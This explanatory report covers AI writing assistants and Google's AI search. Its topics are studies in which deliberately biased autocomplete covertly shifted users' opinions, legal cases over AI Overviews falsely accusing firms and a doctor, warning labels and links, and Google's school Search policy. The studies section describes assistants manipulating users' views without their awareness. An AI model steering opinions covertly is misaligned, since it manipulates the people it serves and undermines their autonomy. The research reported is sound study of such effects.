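In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them an AI assistant set up to argue for one side. Those people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

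A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, which included Jakesch, ran two follow-up experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. Another got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but got no suggestions.

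People who wrote with the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so the new information can't explain the whole shift. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions never accepted one, but their opinions shifted too. This is more surprising because many of them presumably disagreed with the suggestions.

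In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand to see how each person's views changed. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied the biased suggestions. The opinions of those who saw the suggestions again moved towards the AI's position, while those of people who wrote without AI did not. Most of those who saw the suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

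The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others about it right after they finished. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work because similar ones have had some success against misinformation. The team now wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the suggestion as the writer reads it, but has not tested this.

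The cause of the shift is unclear. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, supports something like the second explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they saw. Someone who might have thought of an objection to fracking would instead be deciding whether to accept a sentence in its favour. The study doesn't claim to prove that this causes the change in opinion.

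These experiments show what a biased assistant could do, not what Gmail or Word does now. The researchers deliberately built in the bias and measured opinions only over a short period, so the effect may fade. The same limits apply to the experiment in which one-sided search summaries shifted people's views on raw milk and fluoride. But in that experiment the other side of the argument was on the same page, whereas a person writing an email sees only the suggestion.

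### Suggestions that change style

A model can also influence writing without being instructed to. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans completed four short writing tasks in English. They wrote about their favourite food, public figure and festival, then emailed a boss to ask for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o, which the researchers had not instructed to influence the writing.

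With the AI's suggestions, Indians finished each task 35% faster and Americans 30% faster. AI text made up about half of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans'. But the first food that the AI suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

Indian and American essays became more alike with the suggestions, and most of the movement was towards the American style. The researchers trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the text. It was right 91% of the time for text written without AI and 84% for text written with it. For the leave emails, which gave writers no reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, barely better than the roughly 55% it would have scored by always guessing the larger group.

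Better grammar doesn't seem to be the reason, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indian writers' mistakes. However, the sample is small, and the main similarity test makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats every pairing of an Indian and an American essay as a separate observation even though each essay appears in dozens of pairs. Some people may also welcome help writing a more American email, particularly if their boss is American.

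AI had a weaker effect on what people chose to write about. No Indian participant picked sushi as a favourite food without AI and three did with it, but the share who chose Christmas hardly changed. The essays on Diwali differed more in detail. Those written without AI often described religious customs such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while those written with it tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which are accurate but could describe many other holidays.

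Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether a warning would have helped. An Indian writer can easily see that sushi is the wrong answer and type over it, but a missing detail about Diwali is much harder to notice. Comparing versions would have revealed the problem in the treasurer's budget, but it doesn't help here because the writer never produced a draft without the suggestions.

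## Warning labels, source links and feedback buttons

Telling people that an assistant's writing suggestions were biased did not stop the suggestions from shifting their opinions. The notices that Google and Microsoft put beside generated text have the more modest aim of getting people to check it. Google also provides source links for checking answers and buttons for reporting bad ones. The evidence on the links is better than the evidence on the notices or buttons.

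### From "experimental" to "double-check"

During the 2023 trial, a line above every SGE answer read "Generative AI is experimental. Info quality may vary," according to Search Engine Land.

That September Google added "About this result", a panel that readers could open to see where the answer came from. The panel's text, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Updates To The Search Generative Experience Including Algorithm Improvements* (2023), explained that AI had helped to generate the overview and that information from the web and the Knowledge Graph supported it. It also repeated that quality might vary and suggested visiting the links. Google later extended the panel to the linked pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative Experience Gains "Supportive" Links In About This Result* reports that if neither Wikipedia nor the Knowledge Graph had a description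 of a source, Google sometimes supplied one written by AI.

By April 2025, AI Overviews had a small notice that read "Check important info". In November, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025), Google was testing a much larger one at the bottom of the overview. It advised people to double-check important information and look in multiple places, and had a "Learn more" button. The version The Star quoted in April 2026 was back in the fine print below the overview and read "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses."

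The 2026 wording is better because it names the problem and tells readers what to do about it, whereas "Info quality may vary" is true of any page of search results. But the notice has moved from above the answer to below it, where many people will see it only after reading the answer, or not at all.

Google's plainest warning, that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes", is on a help page that few searchers are likely to open. In December 2024 Google used the page to tell people to think critically about overviews and compare several sources. By June 2026 its advice was more practical, telling people to click the supporting links, try other search results and ask the question in more than one way. Rewording a question can expose an unstable answer, like the one on vaginal cancer that changed each time a charity repeated its search. Rewording helps less when every version of the answer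 relies on the same bad page.

Health warnings have been harder to find than the general notice. In the 2023 trial, health answers came with a warning not to treat them as medical advice. In February 2026 the Guardian reported that health overviews showed no warning when they first appeared. Readers saw one only if they pressed "Show more", below the extra text and in smaller, lighter type.

Google replied that overviews often recommend seeking medical attention in the answer itself. That would be better than a notice at the bottom, because the advice could fit the question. But the 2025 audit of pregnancy and baby-care searches found that few overviews included such advice. Google may have changed this since.

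### Microsoft's warnings

Microsoft displays a similar notice beside Copilot's replies in its office programs, warning that AI-generated content may be incorrect. Users see it while working with Copilot, but it does not appear in the finished document.

Microsoft gives more specific warnings about Excel. In August 2025 it introduced a COPILOT function, which lets users type an instruction into a cell as if it were a formula, for example to sort customer comments by subject, and fills the cells with the model's answer. On its help page, Microsoft advises against using the function for numerical calculations or any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility, and recommends ordinary Excel formulas instead. It also warns against using it for financial reports and legal documents.

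This is good advice, and more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, because it tells people which tasks to do another way. It also rules out much of what people use spreadsheets for. The tennis club treasurer could safely let the function sort members' suggestions but should add up the budget with SUM. But the treasurer would have to read the help page to know this.

Microsoft went further in the October 2025 terms of use for its consumer version of Copilot, where it described Copilot as being for entertainment purposes only and told people not to rely on it for important advice. When the wording attracted attention in the spring of 2026, Microsoft called it outdated and said it would change it. Those terms did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that employers buy. Few people read such terms before asking a question, so the terms affect the company's legal position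 more than users' behavior.

### An experiment with links and labels

A source link lets readers check an answer, but it can also make the answer look well researched to readers who never open the link. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested how links and several kinds of label affect trust. The study recruited 4,927 American adults through Prolific in March and April 2024. The sample roughly matched the adult population in gender and ethnicity, but only 9% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22% of American adults.

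Every participant read answers to the same nine questions, including whether more gun control would reduce crime, how often adults need vaccines and which jobs AI will replace. Li and Aral took the answers unchanged from SGE. They randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups, which differed only in what appeared with the answers.

After each answer, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was. The trust score is the average of these five ratings. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how each group's scores differed from those of people who saw the plain AI answer.

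| Group | People | What appeared with the text | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answer | 814 | A statement that AI had written it | – | – |
| Ordinary search | 842 | The layout of a featured snippet and a statement that AI had not written it | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Source links | 785 | Clickable links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Uncertainty marking | 817 | Coloured highlighting on some statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
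| Other users' feedback | 857 | The percentage of users who had found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation | 812 | An introduction to how AI search works, with its pros and cons | −0.01 | +0.01 |

These are small differences on a seven-point scale, and those in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The paper's first conclusion, that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, is also weak. The main analysis ignores that one person's nine ratings tend to be similar, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Li and Aral therefore ran another test, repeatedly shuffling people between the groups at random to see how often chance alone would produce such results. A difference in trust as large as the one between AI and ordinary search turned up 27% of the time. The test gave stronger support for the effects of links and highlighting, and for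 people's greater willingness to share ordinary results.

### Bad links reassured people as much as good ones

People in the source-links group saw some answers with their original links and some in which Li and Aral had replaced one link with a bad one. They did this for seven of the nine questions, using broken links for five and working links to irrelevant pages for two. Trust was 0.02 points lower for the answers with a bad link, which is not a meaningful difference.

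Li and Aral left two questions out of this comparison because Google's original answers were faulty. One was about how governments fight inflation. The answer included higher public spending and tax cuts, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the links still made people trust that answer more.

The result doesn't show that people would trust an answer whose references were all fake. Each altered answer had only one bad link and its text was unchanged, so a reader could reasonably ignore a dead link. But most participants probably never found out the link was bad. People given links made about 0.3 more clicks per question than people without them. Even if all the extra clicks were on links, that is only about one for every three answers. The count also includes clicks made to enter ratings, so it can't show exactly how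 many links people opened.

Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each question, so the links may have prompted some checking. But most of the extra time went on the first three questions, and the difference later faded. Li and Aral found that people who got a bad link on their first question, when they were paying most attention, were no less trusting. The researchers had told all participants at the start that they might see fictitious information, which is a stronger warning than Google gives.

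In everyday searching, people open the cited sources even less often than they click ordinary results, so for most readers a link mainly shows that a source exists. The quality of the links matters more as a result, because few readers will discover a bad one. In May 2026 Google announced five changes intended to make links in its AI answers more visible and give people more context before they click, as PPC Land (2026) reported. These changes may lead more people to check the sources. But if the experiment's results hold in everyday searching, more visible links will also raise trust in answers that their sources don't support.

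Links raised trust most among people without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology. The effect was clear for the questions on inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six, including vaccines and healthcare.

### Marking doubtful sentences

The uncertainty marking copied a feature of Google's chatbot, which used green when Google had probably found similar content on the web and orange when it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Li and Aral marked statements with valid references in green and claims for which they had found conflicting evidence in orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers marked only in orange than for answers with both colours, the largest effect on trust in the study.

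However, people spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer than others spent on the plain text. This may have been sensible, because they could see from the colours which statements to doubt and had no links to follow. The highlighting therefore made people more sceptical without making them check more. They rated each answer as a whole, so it isn't clear whether they doubted only the orange sentences or also the text around them. Nobody saw green highlighting alone, so the experiment doesn't support the paper's claim that showing the AI's confidence reduces trust even when that confidence is high.

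A company that wants to mark doubtful sentences needs a reliable way to identify them. In the audit of health overviews, the automatic checker HallOumi rejected about a quarter of the statements that human readers judged supported. A similar tool would mark many supported sentences as doubtful, and readers might learn to ignore the warnings.

Li and Aral found that user ratings influenced participants even though the ratings were made up. The "helpful" percentage was a random number between 65% and 95% for good ratings and between 5% and 35% for poor ones. Compared with good ratings, poor ratings lowered trust by 0.21 points and willingness to share by 0.29 points. If Google displayed its own thumbs-up totals beside overviews, they would probably influence readers in the same way, whether or not the people voting had checked anything.

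The explanation was the closest thing in the experiment to "About this result". Li and Aral adapted it from Google's own description of SGE, including the warning that it could misread its sources. On average the explanation had no effect, but it made people without a degree more willing to share the answers, and people who had never used generative AI trusted them more after reading it. It also included an assurance that checking answers against good web pages greatly reduces hallucination, which some readers may have remembered better than the warning.

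No group saw a plain line such as "AI can make mistakes", so the experiment doesn't show whether Google's disclaimer works. The results suggest that a warning attached to a particular sentence has more effect than a general explanation of the technology's limits. Li and Aral also report that people who trusted the answers more clicked more and spent less time on them, but trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in clicks or time spent. The participants were paid a fixed fee to rate answers to questions they had not chosen, so they had much less reason to open the links than someone looking up a drug dose for a child.

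### What happens to a thumbs down

A reader who finds a mistake can report it from the results page. Google added instructions for doing this to its help page in May 2024, during the row over the glue and rocks answers. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the process took six steps: the user had to open a menu, choose "Feedback", select the part of the page that was wrong, pick a category, describe the problem and press "Send".

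By June Google had a shorter method. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon at the bottom of the overview and can then choose "Share more feedback" to explain. Most people will presumably stop after the first click, so a thumbs-down shows Google that they disliked the overview but not whether it was false, badly written or just unwanted.

Google says this feedback helps it improve AI Overviews for everyone. After the 2024 launch, Google (2024) said it had been monitoring feedback and outside reports and acting on the small number of overviews that broke its content policies. An ordinary wrong date does not break those policies. Google does not promise to correct a reported answer or to tell the person who reported it what it decided. It also does not publish how many reports it receives, how many are right or how long a correction takes.

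Most of the corrections known outside Google followed publicity. Google blocked the falsehood about Obama after screenshots spread, and withdrew the liver-test overviews after the Guardian's investigation. The feedback buttons may still be useful, because nobody outside Google would notice a correction prompted by a few hundred clicks.

A more basic weakness is that users can only report errors they notice, so the buttons are better at identifying answers that annoy people than errors that people believe. Someone who believes a wrong closing time may well give the overview a thumbs up and discover the mistake long after leaving the results page.

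### When Google misattributes a page

An AI overview may link to a web page for a claim that the page doesn't make, which can damage the website owner's reputation even if no reader complains. Some publishers raised this with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, when it was drawing up rules for Google's use of their content. Impress, a press regulator, and the Guardian's publisher were among those that wanted a formal complaints process so that publishers could request corrections.

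Google argued that its thumbs up and thumbs down buttons already dealt effectively with systemic factual problems in attribution. The CMA largely accepted this in its *Publisher CR final decision*. It acknowledged that publishers can't see what data Google collects through the buttons, but thought the feedback helped Google refine its models and might resolve publishers' concerns. It decided that a special complaints system would be too onerous because Google's index covers billions of websites and a substantial fraction of them might complain.

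The CMA also dropped a plan to make Google disclose measurements of how factual its AI answers are. Google had objected that the figures would reveal sensitive information to rivals and would not help publishers. The CMA agreed that publishing numbers for Google alone could put it at an unfair disadvantage, since nobody could compare them with figures for other companies' services. It added that it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than its competitors. These are reasonable concerns for a competition regulator, but an error rate would help readers decide whether to check an overview, even without a rival's figure for comparison.

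The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, issued on June 3, 2026, requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately in AI answers shown to people in Britain. Google must also publish an account of how it ensures and measures factuality. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, this account should cover how Google deals with factual errors, although Google may leave out information that would seriously harm its business. According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must also explain how publishers can flag wrong or missing attribution, and it had until December 3 to comply with the requirement.

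Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a page for website owners, covers how the company chooses which pages to link to, how it checks that answers and links are accurate, and what to do about misattributed content. This is more than publishers had in 2024, but the page gives no figure for how often the answers are wrong.

A publisher that remains dissatisfied can withdraw its pages from the AI features. In June 2026 Google began testing a setting for this in Search Console, its service for website owners. Sites that use the setting get no visitors from AI answers, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. The CMA has given Google until March 2027 to let publishers anywhere withhold single pages from AI answers shown to people in Britain. A publisher with one misquoted page could then withdraw only that page.

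Withdrawing pages is a poor remedy for many of the errors that charities found. The Lullaby Trust could not find the claim about its work on a baby bed anywhere online, so it had no page to withdraw. The British Liver Trust objected to figures from American and Indian websites, and removing its pages would only have left the overview with fewer British sources. Google told the CMA that withdrawing individual pages would not solve systemic attribution problems, because the system can write a different answer each time.

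Website owners can also send comments about the new setting, but Google says it generally can't act on individual submissions. It directs owners with questions about how their site appears in Search to a community forum.

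## Court cases over false statements in AI Overviews

People and companies that find false statements about themselves in Google's AI answers can complain to Google, and a few have gone to court. In 2026 two German courts ordered Google to stop repeating such statements. American law gives Google more possible defences than German law does.

### The Munich publishers

The first German case concerned a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints and a subsidiary that sells books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". In January 2026 this search produced two AI Overviews that began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to dishonest business practices. According to the May 28 judgment of the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), they accused the publisher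 of trapping customers in subscriptions, billing people after phone calls that never took place, and often changing its name and web address so that people could not identify it. They also advised readers how to respond.

The first source listed was a law firm's article warning about a different company. The article did not mention the publishers, and none of the other linked pages connected them with that company.

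The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. On February 10 the search still produced a similar overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Some later overviews told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

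In court, Google pointed to bad reviews from customers who had paid for subscriptions and not received them. But German law required Google to show that its damaging factual claims were probably true, and the court found reviews by unknown users insufficient. It therefore treated the claims as untrue for the purposes of the case, without investigating every customer's complaint.

The court prohibited Google from repeating eight claims about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary, and did not limit the ban to Germany. Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000. Google had argued that the disputed texts no longer appeared, but it had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty, and the court thought its algorithms might produce them again. The publishers lost on two points because they had not shown that a claim about working with a debt collector was false, and another statement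 they wanted banned did not appear in either overview.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, so full proceedings could still follow. Google had one month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. In June Google told Xpert.Digital that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, and that the case was about "specific and narrowly defined errors" (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

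### Listing pages and writing answers

German law distinguishes between someone who violates another person's rights directly and someone who contributes to a violation by others. A court can order either to stop without finding them at fault. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that a search engine that lists other people's pages only has to act after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote those pages, so it can't easily investigate the content. The judges also thought the internet would be practically unusable without search engines, and did not want to endanger them with a general duty to check.

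The Munich court found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google's system had written an answer in its own words, organised it under its own headings and added claims that were in none of the sources. Google could compare that answer with the linked pages without contacting their authors. People can also navigate the web with ordinary links, so overviews may be convenient but are not essential. The court concluded that the overviews were Google's own statements and that Google was directly responsible for them.

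The judges also reasoned that the older rule, under which Google only had to act on obvious violations, might have left the publishers with no remedy against anyone. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because it had written nothing about them.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The publishers had already complained, so the court did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. The court gave the free speech protection of AI statements less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm and were mainly part of Google's business, but contrary to Security Management's report, it did not remove that protection.

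Google also argued at the hearing that this sort of liability would make AI in search impossible. The court noted that Google had offered no evidence for this. Liability might still lead Google to show fewer overviews about named companies to reduce its risk. That would protect honest firms from false accusations, but some people who search for a company's name and "scam" would miss an accurate warning.

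### The doctor in Aachen

The second German decision, from September 24, 2026, concerned AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a professor who had been a senior doctor at a university hospital until the end of June. On August 28 a colleague told him what came up in a search for his name and "Freistellung" (releasing an employee from duties).

According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), the answer read like a factual report. It stated that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, been given a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and then received a six-figure settlement. None of this was true of him. The system had apparently attached his name to information about another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles linked in the answer did not name him.

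The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter on September 15 also failed. The regional court in Aachen then banned three versions of the text, less than four weeks after he had learned of the problem. The court relied on a sworn statement from the doctor and on its own knowledge that the criminal case had been against someone else.

The Aachen judges adopted the Munich court's reasoning and applied it to AI Mode. They also stressed that Google had known about the error and refused to correct it. In their view, Google could have found the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is a weak test, because a language model may also accept a false objection. Checking whether the linked articles were about him would have been more reliable.

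### How true facts become a false statement

In both German cases, the AI answer combined information about different people or firms. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this "entity conflation".

An AI Overview can make a false statement even when its sources are accurate. Suppose one web page says that Anna Berg, an invented baker, owns a shop in Kiel, and another reports that a Kiel baker paid a fine for selling underweight loaves. Someone searches for "Anna Berg fine". No page contains both her name and the fine, so the search system fetches one page about each. In writing a single answer about Berg, the model may treat both pages as being about her and falsely state that she paid the fine.

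Google has not published what its system retrieved for the publishers or the doctor, so this is only a likely explanation. It fits the searches, each of which combined a name with an accusation or something close to one. In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete had suggested the accusation.

This kind of error is easy to miss when checking sources. An automatic checker that looks for a suspended sentence in the linked article will find one, but must also check who received it. A person who opened the articles in the Aachen case could also have missed the error, because they would have found a real scandal at the doctor's hospital and might have assumed that the newspaper had withheld his name for legal reasons. The publishers' case was easier to check because the law firm's article was about another company.

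### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota with about 200 employees, noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River. He had sued several other solar companies, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025), so this may be another case of merged identities.

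Wolf River sued Google for defamation in a Minnesota state court on March 11, 2025. Four of its officers joined the suit because some overviews had also named them. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that, according to the complaint, Google cited numerous sources, none of which supported the claims. Google moved the case to federal court that June, and the judge scheduled a pretrial conference for July 23. No ruling on Google's liability has been reported since.

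A Minnesota solar company's suit against Google was one of at least six over AI and defamation filed in the United States in two years, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) reports that in Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely identified him as a sex offender and led to the cancellation of a concert.

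The German injunctions only require Google to stop showing the false statements. Wolf River also says it lost business because of the overviews, and to recover those losses it must link them to the false statements. It has unusually good evidence, because customers named the Google search as their reason for leaving, while most businesses would never learn why a potential customer did not call.

### Fault and immunity in American law

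An American defamation claim normally also requires fault. A private person or company usually has to show at least negligence, meaning that Google failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show that Google knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A language model doesn't know or intend anything in the legal sense, so a court would probably look at whether the people who built and ran it tested it badly, or left an answer in place after being told it was wrong. A record of ignored complaints like the doctor's would make fault easier to prove.

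Companies have had little success blaming the software. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) reports that Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot promised a customer a discount. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a higher court in Hamm, Germany, refused to treat a medical practice's chatbot as a third party after the bot misdescribed the doctors' field. Both businesses could easily have checked what their chatbots said about them, whereas Google's system writes about millions of strangers.

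Google might also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law covers ordinary search results but not content that a company helped to create or develop, and American courts have not settled whether it covers generated summaries.

Google could argue that an overview summarises other people's pages, like the extracts search engines have long shown. That argument is strongest when the overview accurately repeats a false claim from a web page. It is much weaker if Wolf River is right that no linked page contained the claim, because then no third party provided it. Schneier on Security favours liability even when the overview hasn't invented a claim, because an overview rewrites its sources with editorial discretion, as a newspaper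 article does.

### Links and disclaimers as a defence

In Munich, Google argued that sensible users could see from the links that an overview was based on other people's pages, so Google was not taking responsibility for the content. It added at the hearing that users could check the links and generally knew they had to, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly.

The court accepted that users might be able to check the statement but held that this did not excuse it. It compared overviews with newspaper headlines. German courts have long held publishers responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open all the links. After the ruling, Google repeated that people can "dig deeper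 and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

Research on user behaviour supports the court. People rarely open the cited sources, so being able to check them would have protected very few of the publishers' potential customers.

Links helped Google in a trademark case over perfume. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes a Berlin court's June 1 ruling, issued four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews recommended cheaper "scent twins" of its products. The court found that the overviews largely stayed within the ordinary search results and had a link for each statement. It decided that users would see them as search information and that Google had not used the company's trademarks for its own business. The two rulings don't conflict,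 because trademark and defamation law involve different questions. But they suggest that links protect Google better when the linked pages support the text.

In September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected plastic surgeons' complaint against Google over an AI Overview on penis enlargement because the overview was "ultimately not false" when read in full, PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports. The surgeons had sued under competition law, which the judges thought a false overview could break.

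Disclaimers have been tested less in Germany. The Munich court noted that the disputed overviews contained no warning that they might be unreliable. A visible notice that AI can make mistakes would weaken that part of its reasoning, but the comparison with headlines would still apply. If a general notice were enough to protect Google, the company could leave a false accusation online even after a complaint.

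The argument for disclaimers is that they affect how a reasonable reader understands a statement. A judge in the US state of Georgia accepted a version of this argument in May 2025, when ruling for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false statement that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong, but also found that the journalist had not believed the claim and that Walters had shown neither fault nor harm. Wolf River's customers, who were checking a contractor through an ordinary Google search, had less reason to be sceptical, and some cancelled their contracts because of what they read.

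## The dispute over turning AI answers off

People who don't trust AI answers may prefer not to see them. Some users looked for an off switch during Google's 2023 trial and could not find one, and AI Overviews don't have one either. The issue became a public dispute in the United States in November 2026, when Google said schools that rejected AI would lose Google Search on their students' accounts.

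### How the school dispute began

In August 2026 Google added a Gemini tab to Google Classroom, which many schools use to set and collect work. Students could use the tab to get help with assignments and to make quizzes, study guides and flashcards. Google said the tab was on by default for teachers and students of all ages, unless the school had already turned off Gemini in Classroom for students.

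Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* explains that the change affected a school only if its students could already use the Gemini app or another Google AI tool, Gemini Notebook. But Google had not asked those schools first, and several administrators told the New York Times that they learned of the change only afterwards. According to Education Week (2026), Google replied that it had announced the plan in June, giving schools time to prepare, and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time.

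In July, Common Sense Media rated Google's AI-powered Search an "unacceptable risk" for students. A blog post about the rating, *Google's AI Search Is a Minefield for Schools* (2026), warned that a school could not disable the AI without disabling Google Search entirely.

In September the country's two largest school districts restricted student use of generative AI, New York City in elementary and middle schools and Los Angeles for all students. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, then pressed Google about the risks of AI in schools and asked it to explain its research, as Keith reported on October 28 in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (2026).

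### What Google announced

Google announced its new policy six days later. Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be "entirely off" for K-12 student accounts (kindergarten to the end of high school) until an administrator turned them on, according to *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026).

Each product will have its own switch, Ortutay reported in *Google will cut off search access for students at schools* (2026), so a school can apparently turn on Search and leave the Gemini chatbot off. But Search comes with its AI features, so a school that wants no generative AI has to do without Search. Some coverage made the policy sound broader. According to a photo caption in Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026), for example, schools had to enable Gemini too before they could use Search.

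The start date is also uncertain. Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, puts it early next year, and LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* puts it in January. Google set no date in its announcement but promised schools more details beforehand, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (2026). Google told the news agency AFP that the controls would apply worldwide, starting in the United States.

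Google made a concession on the three Gemini products. Critics had complained in August that it turned AI on without asking, and now the products would stay off until a school turned them on. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, said schools should have control over AI in their classrooms. The condition attached to Search caused the anger.

### Google's reasons

Phillips told the New York Times that "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated". If a school has banned AI, its students will see a message from the school that Search is not available. Students may well conclude that the school took Search away, although Google decided not to offer Search without AI.

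Google has used language models for years to interpret queries and rank pages, and could not easily remove them from Search. But the schools are mainly worried about text that a model writes for students, which is easier to remove. Google already shows no AI Overview for many searches. The browser extension in Agarwal and Sen's experiment deleted overviews, and hardly anyone noticed. Merod (2026) reports in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* that Los Angeles has used a third-party app to block overviews since its restrictions began.

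Google could therefore almost certainly offer schools a version of Search without generated answers. It has ordinary business reasons not to, because it would have to build and maintain that version, and the work has become harder since Google combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one flow.

Google also argues that its AI will teach students instead of handing them answers. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced Guided Learning, which takes a student through a problem in steps. It became available in Google Classroom worldwide the same day. EconoTimes reported that Google planned a trial in Search with a group of American schools later in November and would add more districts over the following months.

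This addresses a real complaint, because a student who sees the solution to an equation at the top of the page has little reason to work it out. But Guided Learning in Search was still in trials when Google announced the policy. If the policy starts in January, most schools will have to decide about Search before they have tried the feature meant to make it suitable for them.

### The objections

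Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI. Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, also accused the company of pressuring schools, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools*. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a critic of education technology who could see the business reason for the policy but asked, "from a pure learning angle, why?"

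The pressure the policy puts on schools depends on how easily they can switch search engines. A commenter on Slashdot called Google's position a bluff because schools can use other search engines. But Ross (2026), in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, points out that a district would have to examine each alternative's AI features, its privacy practices and whether it works with the school's systems. Google is by far the largest supplier of education technology to American schools, and many students work on Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's software. A small district may not have the staff to make the switch.

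Josh Golin, the executive director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, urged schools to turn off both Google's AI and its search engine. He accused Google of trying to build lifetime brand loyalty and wanted students to learn ways of doing research beyond "search and click". If many schools took this advice, Google could lose some of its future users.

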